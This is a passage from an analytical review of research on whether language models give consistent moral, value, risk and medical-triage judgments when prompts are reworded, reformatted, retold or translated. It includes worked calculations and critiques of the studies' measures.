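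They then reworded the phrases that expressed values, replacing 20% to 100% of the words. The flip rate stayed below 9% at every level. When they reversed the meaning as a control, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred B, the flip rate rose sharply. The control is important because a model that ignored the patient's wishes would also pass the paraphrase test.

Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between paraphrases and repeats. This does not rule one out, since a rate of 8% would be well over twice the baseline. It is safer to conclude that paraphrasing changed fewer than six more answers per hundred than repetition did. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports a similar result for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With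 only ten pairs, however, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

### Paraphrases and related questions

The best-known evidence that models are consistent comes from Moore and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and open-weight models such as Llama 3 in 2024. Of their 8,000 questions, about 760 are distinct, and the rest are translations and paraphrases. The distinct questions cover 180 topics, and each has five wordings.

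Instead of counting flips, they measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved. For two versions of a question, the method finds the distribution *C* midway between the two sets of probabilities and measures each set's distance from it. If *P* is one set and *M* is the average of *P* and *C*, the distance is

√(½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *C* ln(*C*/*M*))

where the sums run over the possible answers. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 70% to 30% after a paraphrase. Then *C* is 50–50, *M* is 60–40 for the first version, and the distance is about 0.14. The second version gives the same figure by symmetry. A change from certain "yes" to certain "no" scores 0.46, the maximum. A model can therefore change its most likely answer and still score less than a third of the maximum.

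The table shows the distances between answers to related questions on US topics, in English. Smaller distances mean more consistency. The base model is Llama 3 before it was trained to be a chat model.

| Respondent | Average over topics | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat model | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

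Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as their 165 human participants, 84 of whom answered related questions and 81 paraphrases. But the participants could answer only "yes" or "no", while the researchers read the models' probabilities. A shift from 55% to 45% may therefore count as a complete reversal in a person but as almost no inconsistency in a model. The researchers acknowledge this, and the gap between people and models shrank when they used a measure based only on final answers.

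Models were less consistent on controversial topics. The Llama 3 chat model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent.

Part of this gap may come from the questions. On euthanasia, one question asks whether it should be legal and another asks whether people could misuse it if it were. Somebody can say "yes" to both, but the scoring counts the first "yes" as support and the second as opposition. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial US questions and only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that tended to say "yes" would look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Forward- and reverse-keyed items have the same problem. These differences between questions cannot explain the whole gap, because models were also less consistent across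 paraphrases of controversial questions, where "yes" keeps the same meaning.

### Option order and answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell kept the questions the same but changed the answer scale in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They gave 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version of a scale might run from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important", and another might reverse the labels. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

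Both changes shifted the answers of all five models. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A shift that large from reversing the scale could change which country a model seems to resemble. The effect can be larger in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale shifted the answers of Phi-3-mini versions by about 0.20 on average.

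The numbers ran from 1 to 4 down the page in both of Khan and colleagues' versions. Their test therefore cannot distinguish a preference for low numbers from a preference for options near the top. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated such effects for ten models on twenty moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offers a course of action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Some prompts ask whether the model approves of it and others whether the model opposes it. If *p* is the probability of "yes" to the first question and *q* the probability of "no" to the second, then

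support for the action = *p* + *q* − 1

lean towards "yes" = *p* − *q*

Support and lean both run from −1 to 1. A model with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.9 has almost neutral support (0.1) but leans strongly towards "no" (−0.7). An evaluator would record a firm objection if they asked only whether the model approved, and near-total acceptance if they asked only whether it opposed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest lean, at −0.91. Listing "no" before "yes" in half the prompts showed that −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning leaned by only −0.08 and would have passed this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, the model leaned by 0.42 towards agreeing with the question's proposal, whether that was to approve or to oppose.

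The same models gave fairly stable answers when they rated each action instead. Huang used 24 versions of the rating questions, with different scales, directions and wordings. A model's estimated support varied little between equivalent versions, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, while support across the dilemmas covered the whole range from −1 to 1. The ratings also correlated well with the decisions that models wrote in free text (median 0.87). Yes/no answers can therefore misrepresent a model's position on a dilemma even when that position is stable in other formats.

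Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. It favoured some nationalities over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. The forced choices are poor evidence of how much the model values different lives, though they may still show how it breaks ties, which matters if a real task forces it to choose.

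### Comparing noise with differences between models

Even a small effect of wording can be too large if the models under comparison are very similar. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, addressed this with a noise-to-signal ratio. For one model and one question,

ratio = (*σ*repeat + *σ*wording) / *σ*models

The first term is the standard deviation of the model's answers to the same prompt across ten random seeds. The second is the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the typical difference between models.

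Suppose several models rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. One model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across repeats and 0.8 across wordings, and the models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratio of that model's variation to the variation between models is (0.4 + 0.8)/1.5 = 0.8. If the models' averages were closer together, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the ratio would be 1.2, even though this model's answers would be just as stable.

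Nguyen and Ahmad applied the ratio to twelve models and ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a "cultural map". They excluded three model-question pairs in which the model refused to answer, because scoring a refusal as zero variation would make the model look perfectly stable. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the remaining 117 pairs (42%), with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. Larger models were not always more reliable. For GPT-4o, the ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o mini.

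The 42% is probably too high as a measure of noise. Adding two standard deviations overstates their combined effect if they are independent. In the example with similar models, the usual formula gives √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89, which brings the ratio below 1. The ratio also describes a single answer to a single wording, and averaging over many wordings can reduce the noise.

Even after averaging over ten descriptions of the respondent, a change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The map therefore supports only broad conclusions, such as that all ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell on the side that emphasises self-expression over survival.

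### Changing who tells the story

People who ask a model about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that they needed more information.

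A fifth model wrote altered versions of the posts. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Edits the researchers classed as changes in point of view flipped 24.3%. The researchers conclude that surface edits change verdicts about as often as repeating the question does, because the models disagreed with their own verdicts between 4% and 13% of the time when asked about the same post again.

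But those figures are the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the most common of the three. Three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model departs from its usual verdict 2% of the time, three runs fail to agree about 6% of the time, but a single new answer differs only about 2% of the time. With two plausible verdicts, the comparable baseline is between one third and two thirds of the published figure:

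| Model | Three runs not all the same | Comparable baseline | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

In this comparison, surface edits had slightly more effect than repetition on every model except DeepSeek V3. The point-of-view changes had a clear effect against either baseline.

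It is less clear that point of view caused the verdicts to flip. One version of the stories kept the first-person narrator but removed the forum's language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This change alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Another version retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. Most of the effect therefore appeared without a change of narrator. The forum's vocabulary may lead a model to judge as the forum's members do. The researchers also adapted the judging instructions to each format, which could account for some of the flips.

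### Is a new narrator new evidence?

A change of narrator can give a sensible judge a reason to change the verdict, because people in a quarrel choose which details to mention and a neutral observer has less reason to leave things out. Suppose a person in a quarrel would give a certain favourable account of their own conduct 60% of the time if they were blameless and 40% of the time if they were at fault. A neutral observer would give the same account 90% of the time if that person were blameless and 10% of the time if they were at fault. A judge who starts at even odds should then put the chance that the person is blameless at 60% after hearing the account from that person and at 90% after hearing it from the observer.

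The third-person results don't fit this explanation, under which models should mostly have cleared the narrator. Instead, models blamed one party less often and blamed both or neither more often, which counts against the narrator in some cases and in the narrator's favour in others. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can change how deliberate an action seems or how close the people seem. Their 24.3% therefore overestimates pure inconsistency by an unknown amount.

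Other studies change the model's role, which is a bigger change than rewording the question. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o judged dilemmas as an outsider, as the narrator or as the narrator's opponent. Its average scores, where higher means less blame for the narrator, were 2.72, 3.30 and 1.82, respectively. The prompt told the model to imagine being one of the parties, so it was at least partly following instructions when it took that party's side. *ABHBench* (2026) put models in the position of an android that has to decide whether to shoot. Rewriting the prompts so that the model judged the android from outside changed how often some models chose to shoot. A person might also think an action is permissible for someone else but refuse to do it themselves. The first-person version is the relevant one for predicting what an AI agent will do.

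Even a short description of a role can contain information that is relevant to a model's answer. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and treated the change of role as trivial. But they described the hiring manager as working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". That detail is plainly relevant to long-term versus short-term orientation, where the role affected ratings most.

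### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the posts the same. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post and answered freely, 55% of verdicts changed. They conclude that the instructions matter more than how the story is told.

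The comparison is not quite fair, because this test used equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. Blaming the other party was by far the most stable verdict. It made up 55.6% of verdicts on the full set but only a quarter of this sample, which would raise the flip rate. The 55% flip rate also includes classification errors, because another model turned free-form advice into a verdict, and two human raters doing this agreed only 66% of the time.

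But classification errors alone cannot explain how much the free-form answers differed. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2% when they answered freely. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel will therefore be told they were wrong far less often than the structured test suggests. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same kind of sample.

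### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure can make the same behaviour look stable or unstable. Take again a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 70% to 30%:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance used by Moore and colleagues | 0.14, with a maximum of 0.46 |
| Most likely answer | Flips from "yes" to "no" |
| Average answer, with "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 | Shifts by 0.40, over three times the spread between countries |
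| One sampled answer to each version | Differ 58% of the time, compared with 42% for repeats |

Counting how often an answer changes can exaggerate instability on scales with many points. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different number than the first prompt did, but the standard deviation of the answers was only 1.23 points.

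Measures of how closely a model matches human survey answers also disagree. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared two common measures for small open-weight models and found a correlation of only 0.47 between them. The results also depended on how the model generated its answers. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the same measure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

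The studies also used different baselines to answer different questions. Moore and colleagues asked whether models are less consistent than people, Khan and colleagues asked whether a change of format matters more than nationality, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether noise hides the differences between models. The first and third findings are compatible because a model could be more consistent than people and still be impossible to tell apart from other models.

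The kind of change made to the prompt probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. Paraphrases that keep the question, the options and the narrator change few verdicts in capable models. The larger effects come mainly from changing the answer format, the instructions or the setting of the story. Changing the tone has large effects on some models and almost none on others.

Rewording is more likely to change a model's answer when the question is a close call. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that varied between identical runs were roughly twice as likely to flip after a post was edited as verdicts that were nearly constant. Moore and colleagues' result for controversial topics is consistent with this. A test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore make a model look stable, even if its answers to hard questions depend heavily on wording.

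## Asking the same question in different languages

A good translation, like a good paraphrase, keeps the question, the options and the narrator the same. But translation is a harder test of consistency, because a model could answer differently in Japanese than in English for any of three reasons. The words change, and some have no exact equivalent. A question in Japanese also suggests that the user lives in Japan, so the model may base its answer on Japanese prices, laws or hospitals. And most models are trained on far more English than Japanese text, so they may interpret the question less accurately in Japanese.

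### Controls for translation

| Possible cause of a different answer | Control |
|---|---|
| The translation changed the meaning | Translate the question back into English and run that version too |
| One particular phrasing had an effect | Use several paraphrases in each language |
| The model misunderstood | Ask a factual question about the scenario, such as who would be harmed |
| The model assumed a different country | State the same location in every language |
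| The model's answers vary anyway | Measure repeat disagreement in each language |

To measure the effect of language, disagreement between languages should be compared with the average of the repeat disagreement within each language, because a model's answers may vary more in other languages than in English. Suppose a model answers "A" 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Swahili. Two English runs disagree 18% of the time, two Swahili runs 48%, and one run in each language 42%. Language would seem to have a large effect if 42% were compared only with the English baseline, and no effect if it were compared only with the Swahili one. The average of the two baselines is 33%, which leaves 9 points. This is the square of the difference between the two rates, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and the same formula works for any question with two options.

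### Lotteries in English and Chinese

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini role-play real people who had answered lottery surveys in four cities. Each prompt gave the person's age, gender, education, income and city. The researchers took the majority answer from three runs and estimated constant relative risk aversion, where zero is risk-neutral and higher numbers mean more caution. They ran the Hong Kong and Nanjing surveys in both Chinese and English.

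| Survey | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

Language made a large difference only to GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing. One of the Nanjing lotteries offered an equal chance of 3.85 or 0.10. By these estimates, GPT-4o would exchange that lottery for a guaranteed 1.51 when asked in English and 0.67 when asked in Chinese, while the human respondents would want 1.82. The other three differences were much smaller. For Hong Kong, o1-mini became less cautious in Chinese.

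Chinese prompts moved all four estimates further from the human ones, even though most of the respondents had answered in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned too little from Chinese text. That is plausible, but there are only four comparisons, and three of the changes are small. The prompts named the city in both languages, so the models did not have to guess it from the language. But because the study used only one Chinese wording, it cannot show whether the cause was poor understanding or a quirk of the translation. The models were predicting other people's choices, so the estimates do not describe the models' own risk attitudes.

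Language also had a large effect in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked six models whether they would accept an inconvenience in return for a payment of between €0.10 and €1,000. Switching from English affected the answers more than any other change to the prompt, even for a Llama model that the other changes barely affected. The differences did not clearly follow the cost of living where each language is spoken.

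### Value questions

Moore and colleagues found that large models gave relatively consistent answers to value questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 produced the translations. Two of the researchers read the English versions. Fluent speakers checked the other languages, but they compared paraphrases within each language and did not compare the translations with the originals. The human participants answered only in English, so the study cannot show whether bilingual people would be more or less consistent than the models.

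According to the published description of the questions, answering "yes" means support for the topic in 65% of the controversial US questions in English, German and Japanese, but in only 35% of their Chinese versions. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the difference may be due to a misprint or a reversed answer key. If the scoring used a reversed key, a model that gave the same answers in English and Chinese would be scored as inconsistent, and the models' true consistency would be higher than reported.

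Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They prompted each model in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese to imagine surveying people on a topic, rather than to give its own view, and calculated the share of imaginary respondents in favour. They measured self-consistency by correlating these shares with those the model produced when it answered on the same topics again. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across countries in human survey data and was lower for the models, particularly outside English.

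This does not show that individual people are more consistent than models. The human figures come from repeatedly resampling each country's respondents and comparing the averages, so nobody answered twice. The models' figures also include the effect of varying the prompt, whereas the survey questions kept one wording. Small imaginary surveys are also imprecise. If half of a population favours something, the share in favour among ten randomly chosen people has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Still, greater noise outside English is a problem for any comparison between languages, because it can be mistaken for a change of values.

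Models that are better at a language don't always match its speakers' opinions more closely. Among the Gemma models, the more proficient ones tended to match more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more proficient models tended to match less closely.

### Moral dilemmas

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) covers the most languages of any test. The researchers used Google Translate to put 460 dilemmas into 107 languages, with the options in both orders. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups, which differ in species, number, gender, age, fitness or social status. The researchers measured how often each of 19 models saved, for example, the younger group, and how much its preferences varied between languages. The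 standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

Models did not generally match human judgements better in widely spoken languages. This is some evidence that poor understanding is not the main cause of the variation, although the number of speakers is only a rough guide to the amount of training text. Differences in wording probably explain part of it. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases in each of 14 languages, the answers to two paraphrases in the same language differed 19% of the time.

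Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, tested models on similar dilemmas in ten languages, using human translations. They too found that the models' preferences changed with the language and did not match those of its speakers. But the two studies disagree about Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues found it among the three models closest to human judgements, while Vida and colleagues found that it tended to save fewer people rather than more, and pets rather than humans.

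A misunderstanding could explain the reversal. Vida and colleagues asked models to choose scenario "1" or "2", and each scenario described who would be run over. If Llama gave the number of the group it wanted to save, its preferences would appear reversed. The other study avoided this by starting the model's answer with a phrase about whom the car "should save". Asking Llama who would die in each scenario would have shown whether it misunderstood. The share of unusable sessions also ranged from 1% in English to 38% in Arabic.

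The models in both studies are now old. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on Reddit posts about quarrels and on Chinese dilemmas. For nine of them, it separately varied the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. Models were generally more lenient in Chinese.

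Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language, but this is true only of the average verdict. On the Reddit posts, changing the story language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, it flipped considerably more for several models. Many of those flips must have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

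Changing the reasoning language while keeping the story the same flipped 19.3% of verdicts. Surface edits flipped 7.5% in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of posts from the same forum, although the models and possible verdicts were different. Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't tell how many verdicts would flip if they repeated the same prompt. Results were similar when they used Google Translate instead of a language model for the translations, so translation errors are an unlikely explanation. However, they told the model it was a native Chinese speaker when they asked it to reason in Chinese, and its reasoning was only about a quarter as long. The persona or the shorter reasoning could explain some of the leniency.

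The models' priorities were more stable than their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm and loyalty affected each model's judgements, then ranked the considerations. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across the language conditions. Language seems to have changed the models' strictness more than their priorities.

Local values do not seem to explain all such differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open-weight models with human judgements in six languages. The models generally matched the human judgements best in English, even when those judgements came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. If the models had been adapting to local values, they should have matched better in the local language.

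### Medical triage

In medical triage, a model may have good reason to take the user's country into account. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, which suggests that it understood the symptoms. The table shows how often it recommended the emergency room in 30 runs per condition.

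| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |

When the model translated the Japanese prompt into English before answering, the rate rose from 0% to 37%, so the Japanese version still contained the medical content. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo reduced the rate from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai reduced it to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs.

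Location clearly affects the advice, but it cannot fully explain the differences between languages. If language mattered only through the assumed country, stating the country should have made the six rates equal, but they ranged from 40% to 97%, a wider spread than before. Perhaps the model treated a Chinese speaker in the United States as a visitor without a regular doctor. Wong tested only one set of symptoms on one model, with one wording per language, so these effects may be larger or smaller in other cases.

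A model's decision can depend even on the script a message is written in. *Script Gap* (2025), which tested messages in Indian languages, describes one about a patient who had had colon surgery three days earlier. The model interpreted the message correctly in both the native script and Roman letters, but its triage decision differed between the two.

In weaker models, poor language skills are a more likely cause. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, translated 100 emergencies into 29 languages. Human assessors gave consistent urgency ratings across languages, but for one emergency that they all rated "High", Llama 3.2's labels ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". Llama 3.2 is a small model that officially supports only eight languages, so its labels are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

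### Should the answers be the same?

People disagree about whether such differences are faults. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes this disagreement in medicine. Those who favour consistency argue that a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and that a worse answer in Hindi than in English could lead to deaths. Most multilingual medical tests reflect this view by keeping the same correct answer in every translation.

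Those who favour adaptation reply that good medical advice differs between countries. For example, American osteoporosis guidelines use about ten variables to estimate fracture risk, while those in German-speaking countries use more than fifty. Dietary advice for Indian women lost marks on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose scoring rules reflect Western clinical norms, because it did not match a list of fish for the US market. Neither side has tested which approach leads to better outcomes for patients.

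Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. Anthropologists preferred adaptation, with only 19% choosing consistency. Language technology researchers and medical professionals were divided, with 61% and 54% choosing consistency, respectively. Among medical professionals, support for consistency was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States.

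The researchers also asked 11 open-weight models to answer the question in the roles of the same professionals. The models overstated the medical and technical groups' support for consistency, and their answers depended on the language of the prompt. In the medical role, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English and 69% in German.

The survey's two options were that language should not influence the answer and that answers should follow the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. It offered no middle position, though someone might reasonably think that advice should depend on where patients live but not on their language. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires, so language is a poor guide to the local health system. Wong suggests asking where the patient is or stating it in the prompt. That would let a model follow local guidelines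 without giving a Hindi speaker in San Francisco different advice from an English-speaking neighbour.

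## Comparing one model's risk attitude across navigation, medicine, finance and military crises

Gemini 3.5 Flash reported about the same level of danger but made different decisions when the language of a triage question changed. A change of domain can alter the perceived danger as well as the decisions. A model that flies a drone cautiously but invests boldly may tolerate less risk in flying than in investing, or it may rate flying as more dangerous.

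### Separating perceived danger from attitude to danger

In each trial of *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), a model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). They then estimated how the decision depended on the rating. If two models both rate a situation at 60 and one acts more boldly, their ratings cannot explain the difference.

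The estimate uses ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. If *x* is the danger rating divided by 100 and *Y* is the decision, then

log-odds of (*Y* ≤ *k*) = *θ*k − *βx*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4

The four thresholds *θ*k set where the model moves from one decision to the next. The slope *β*, which the researchers call risk sensitivity, is how strongly decisions respond to danger. A negative *β* means that more danger makes cautious decisions more likely. These probabilities give the average decision *E*(*x*) at each level of danger, and the risk attitude score is the area under that curve:

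area = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

This is the average decision over all danger levels from 0 to 100, so it lies between 1 (always most cautious) and 5 (always most aggressive).

Two invented models, G and H, have the same slope, *β* = −8. G's thresholds are −7, −5, −3 and −1, and each of H's is 2 lower.

| Model | Average decision at danger 25 | At danger 50 | At danger 75 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3.95 | 3.00 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
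| H | 4.68 | 3.95 | 3.00 | 3.80 |

Both models become more cautious as danger rises, but H is bolder at every rating and gets the higher score.

### The three tasks

In the navigation task, the model steers a drone across a 10-row, 20-column grid. The goal is in the same row as the start, with walls in between, and a hidden wind shifts the drone by up to three columns per step. After the trial, the model reads a summary and rates how dangerous the environment was. Its decision score compares how often it moved up or down with how often it moved forward while the wind was blowing, and more vertical movement counts as more caution.

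In the triage task, the model follows a simulated patient's vital signs over up to 12 updates, rates the patient's risk and assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index. The index runs from 1 (patients who need immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (non-urgent cases). Assigning a more urgent level counts as more cautious.

In the investment task, the model receives the recent price changes of three assets with low, medium and high volatility. It rates the market's risk and divides a sum of money between the assets. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as a bolder choice.

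Six models completed 100 trials of each of the three tasks under randomly varied conditions, and 100 people did the same tasks in a browser. The models date from 2025, and all six developers have since released newer ones.

### Repeatability by model

Sun and colleagues also ran each model 30 times under each of three fixed conditions, with low, moderate and high danger. The table gives the spread of the danger ratings as their standard deviation divided by their mean, in percent, averaged over the tasks. The other columns show how often a model made its most common decision when its danger ratings were similar.

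| Model | Spread of danger ratings | Usual decision, navigation | Usual decision, triage | Usual decision, investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same answers every time, while Grok 4 chose its usual triage level in only two thirds of trials. Qwen3 Max's high figure comes mainly from navigation, where the spread of its ratings was 51.6%, although its decisions there never varied. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean also exaggerates variation in safe conditions, because a standard deviation of 5 points is 50% of a mean rating of 10 but only 6% of a mean of 80.

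### Do the models keep their order?

The main claim of Sun and colleagues is that models keep their rank order across tasks. These are the ranks, from 1 for the most cautious to 6 for the most aggressive:

| Model | Navigation | Triage | Investment | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
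| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The main statistic is Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The paper reports *W* = 1.00 (*p* = 0.017), but only after excluding Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model in navigation and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

Grok 4 accounts for all the disagreement between the navigation and triage rankings. The six models form 15 pairs. The 10 pairs without Grok 4 keep the same order in both domains, and the five pairs with it reverse. Kendall's rank correlation is therefore (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33, which could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.469). The correlation between navigation and investment is also 0.33. All six models rank in the same order in triage and investment, giving a correlation of 1.00 (*p* = 0.003).

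The paper gives no *W* for all six models, so the following figure is this report's own calculation. The rank sums average 10.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 97.5. With three tasks and six models,

*W* = 12 × 97.5 / (3² × (6³ − 6)) ≈ 0.62

The usual chi-square approximation gives *p* ≈ 0.10, so the evidence for a common order across the three tasks is suggestive at best when every model is included.

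Reporting a perfect pattern after dropping the one model that breaks it is a poor test of the pattern. Of the six models, the most cautious in triage was the most aggressive at flying a drone, so a buyer who wanted a cautious drone pilot would choose the wrong model by relying on triage results.

Still, the agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be luck. Three random orderings of five models would all match only once in 14,400 times. Even if a researcher could drop any one of six models to get a match, the chance would be at most 1 in 2,400. Something seems to rank these five models consistently, but it may not be their risk attitude.

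The models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed across tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that risk sensitivity depends on features of each task, such as how far apart the decision categories are. A model's average caution in one domain is therefore a weak predictor of how sharply it will react to increasing danger in another.

### What else could keep the models in order

Model H's curve has the same shape as model G's but sits 25 points to the right. H may be bolder than G, or the two models may treat every patient identically while H consistently rates danger 25 points higher. Such a response bias could persist across tasks and produce a stable order of models even if their risk attitudes did not differ.

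One check would be to ignore the ratings and compare what the models did under identical conditions. If GPT-5.2 also puts more money into the volatile asset than other models do when all of them see the same prices, its boldness isn't just an effect of how it assigns ratings. That comparison can't show whether a model sees less danger or is more willing to accept it, so neither analysis is enough alone. Boldness in both would be much more convincing evidence.

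In the navigation task, the model rates the danger after the flight, when it has already read how many collisions it had and how the trial ended. A model that flew boldly and crashed has good reason to call the environment dangerous, so the decision can influence the rating that is supposed to explain it. In the other two tasks, the model gives its rating and decision together.

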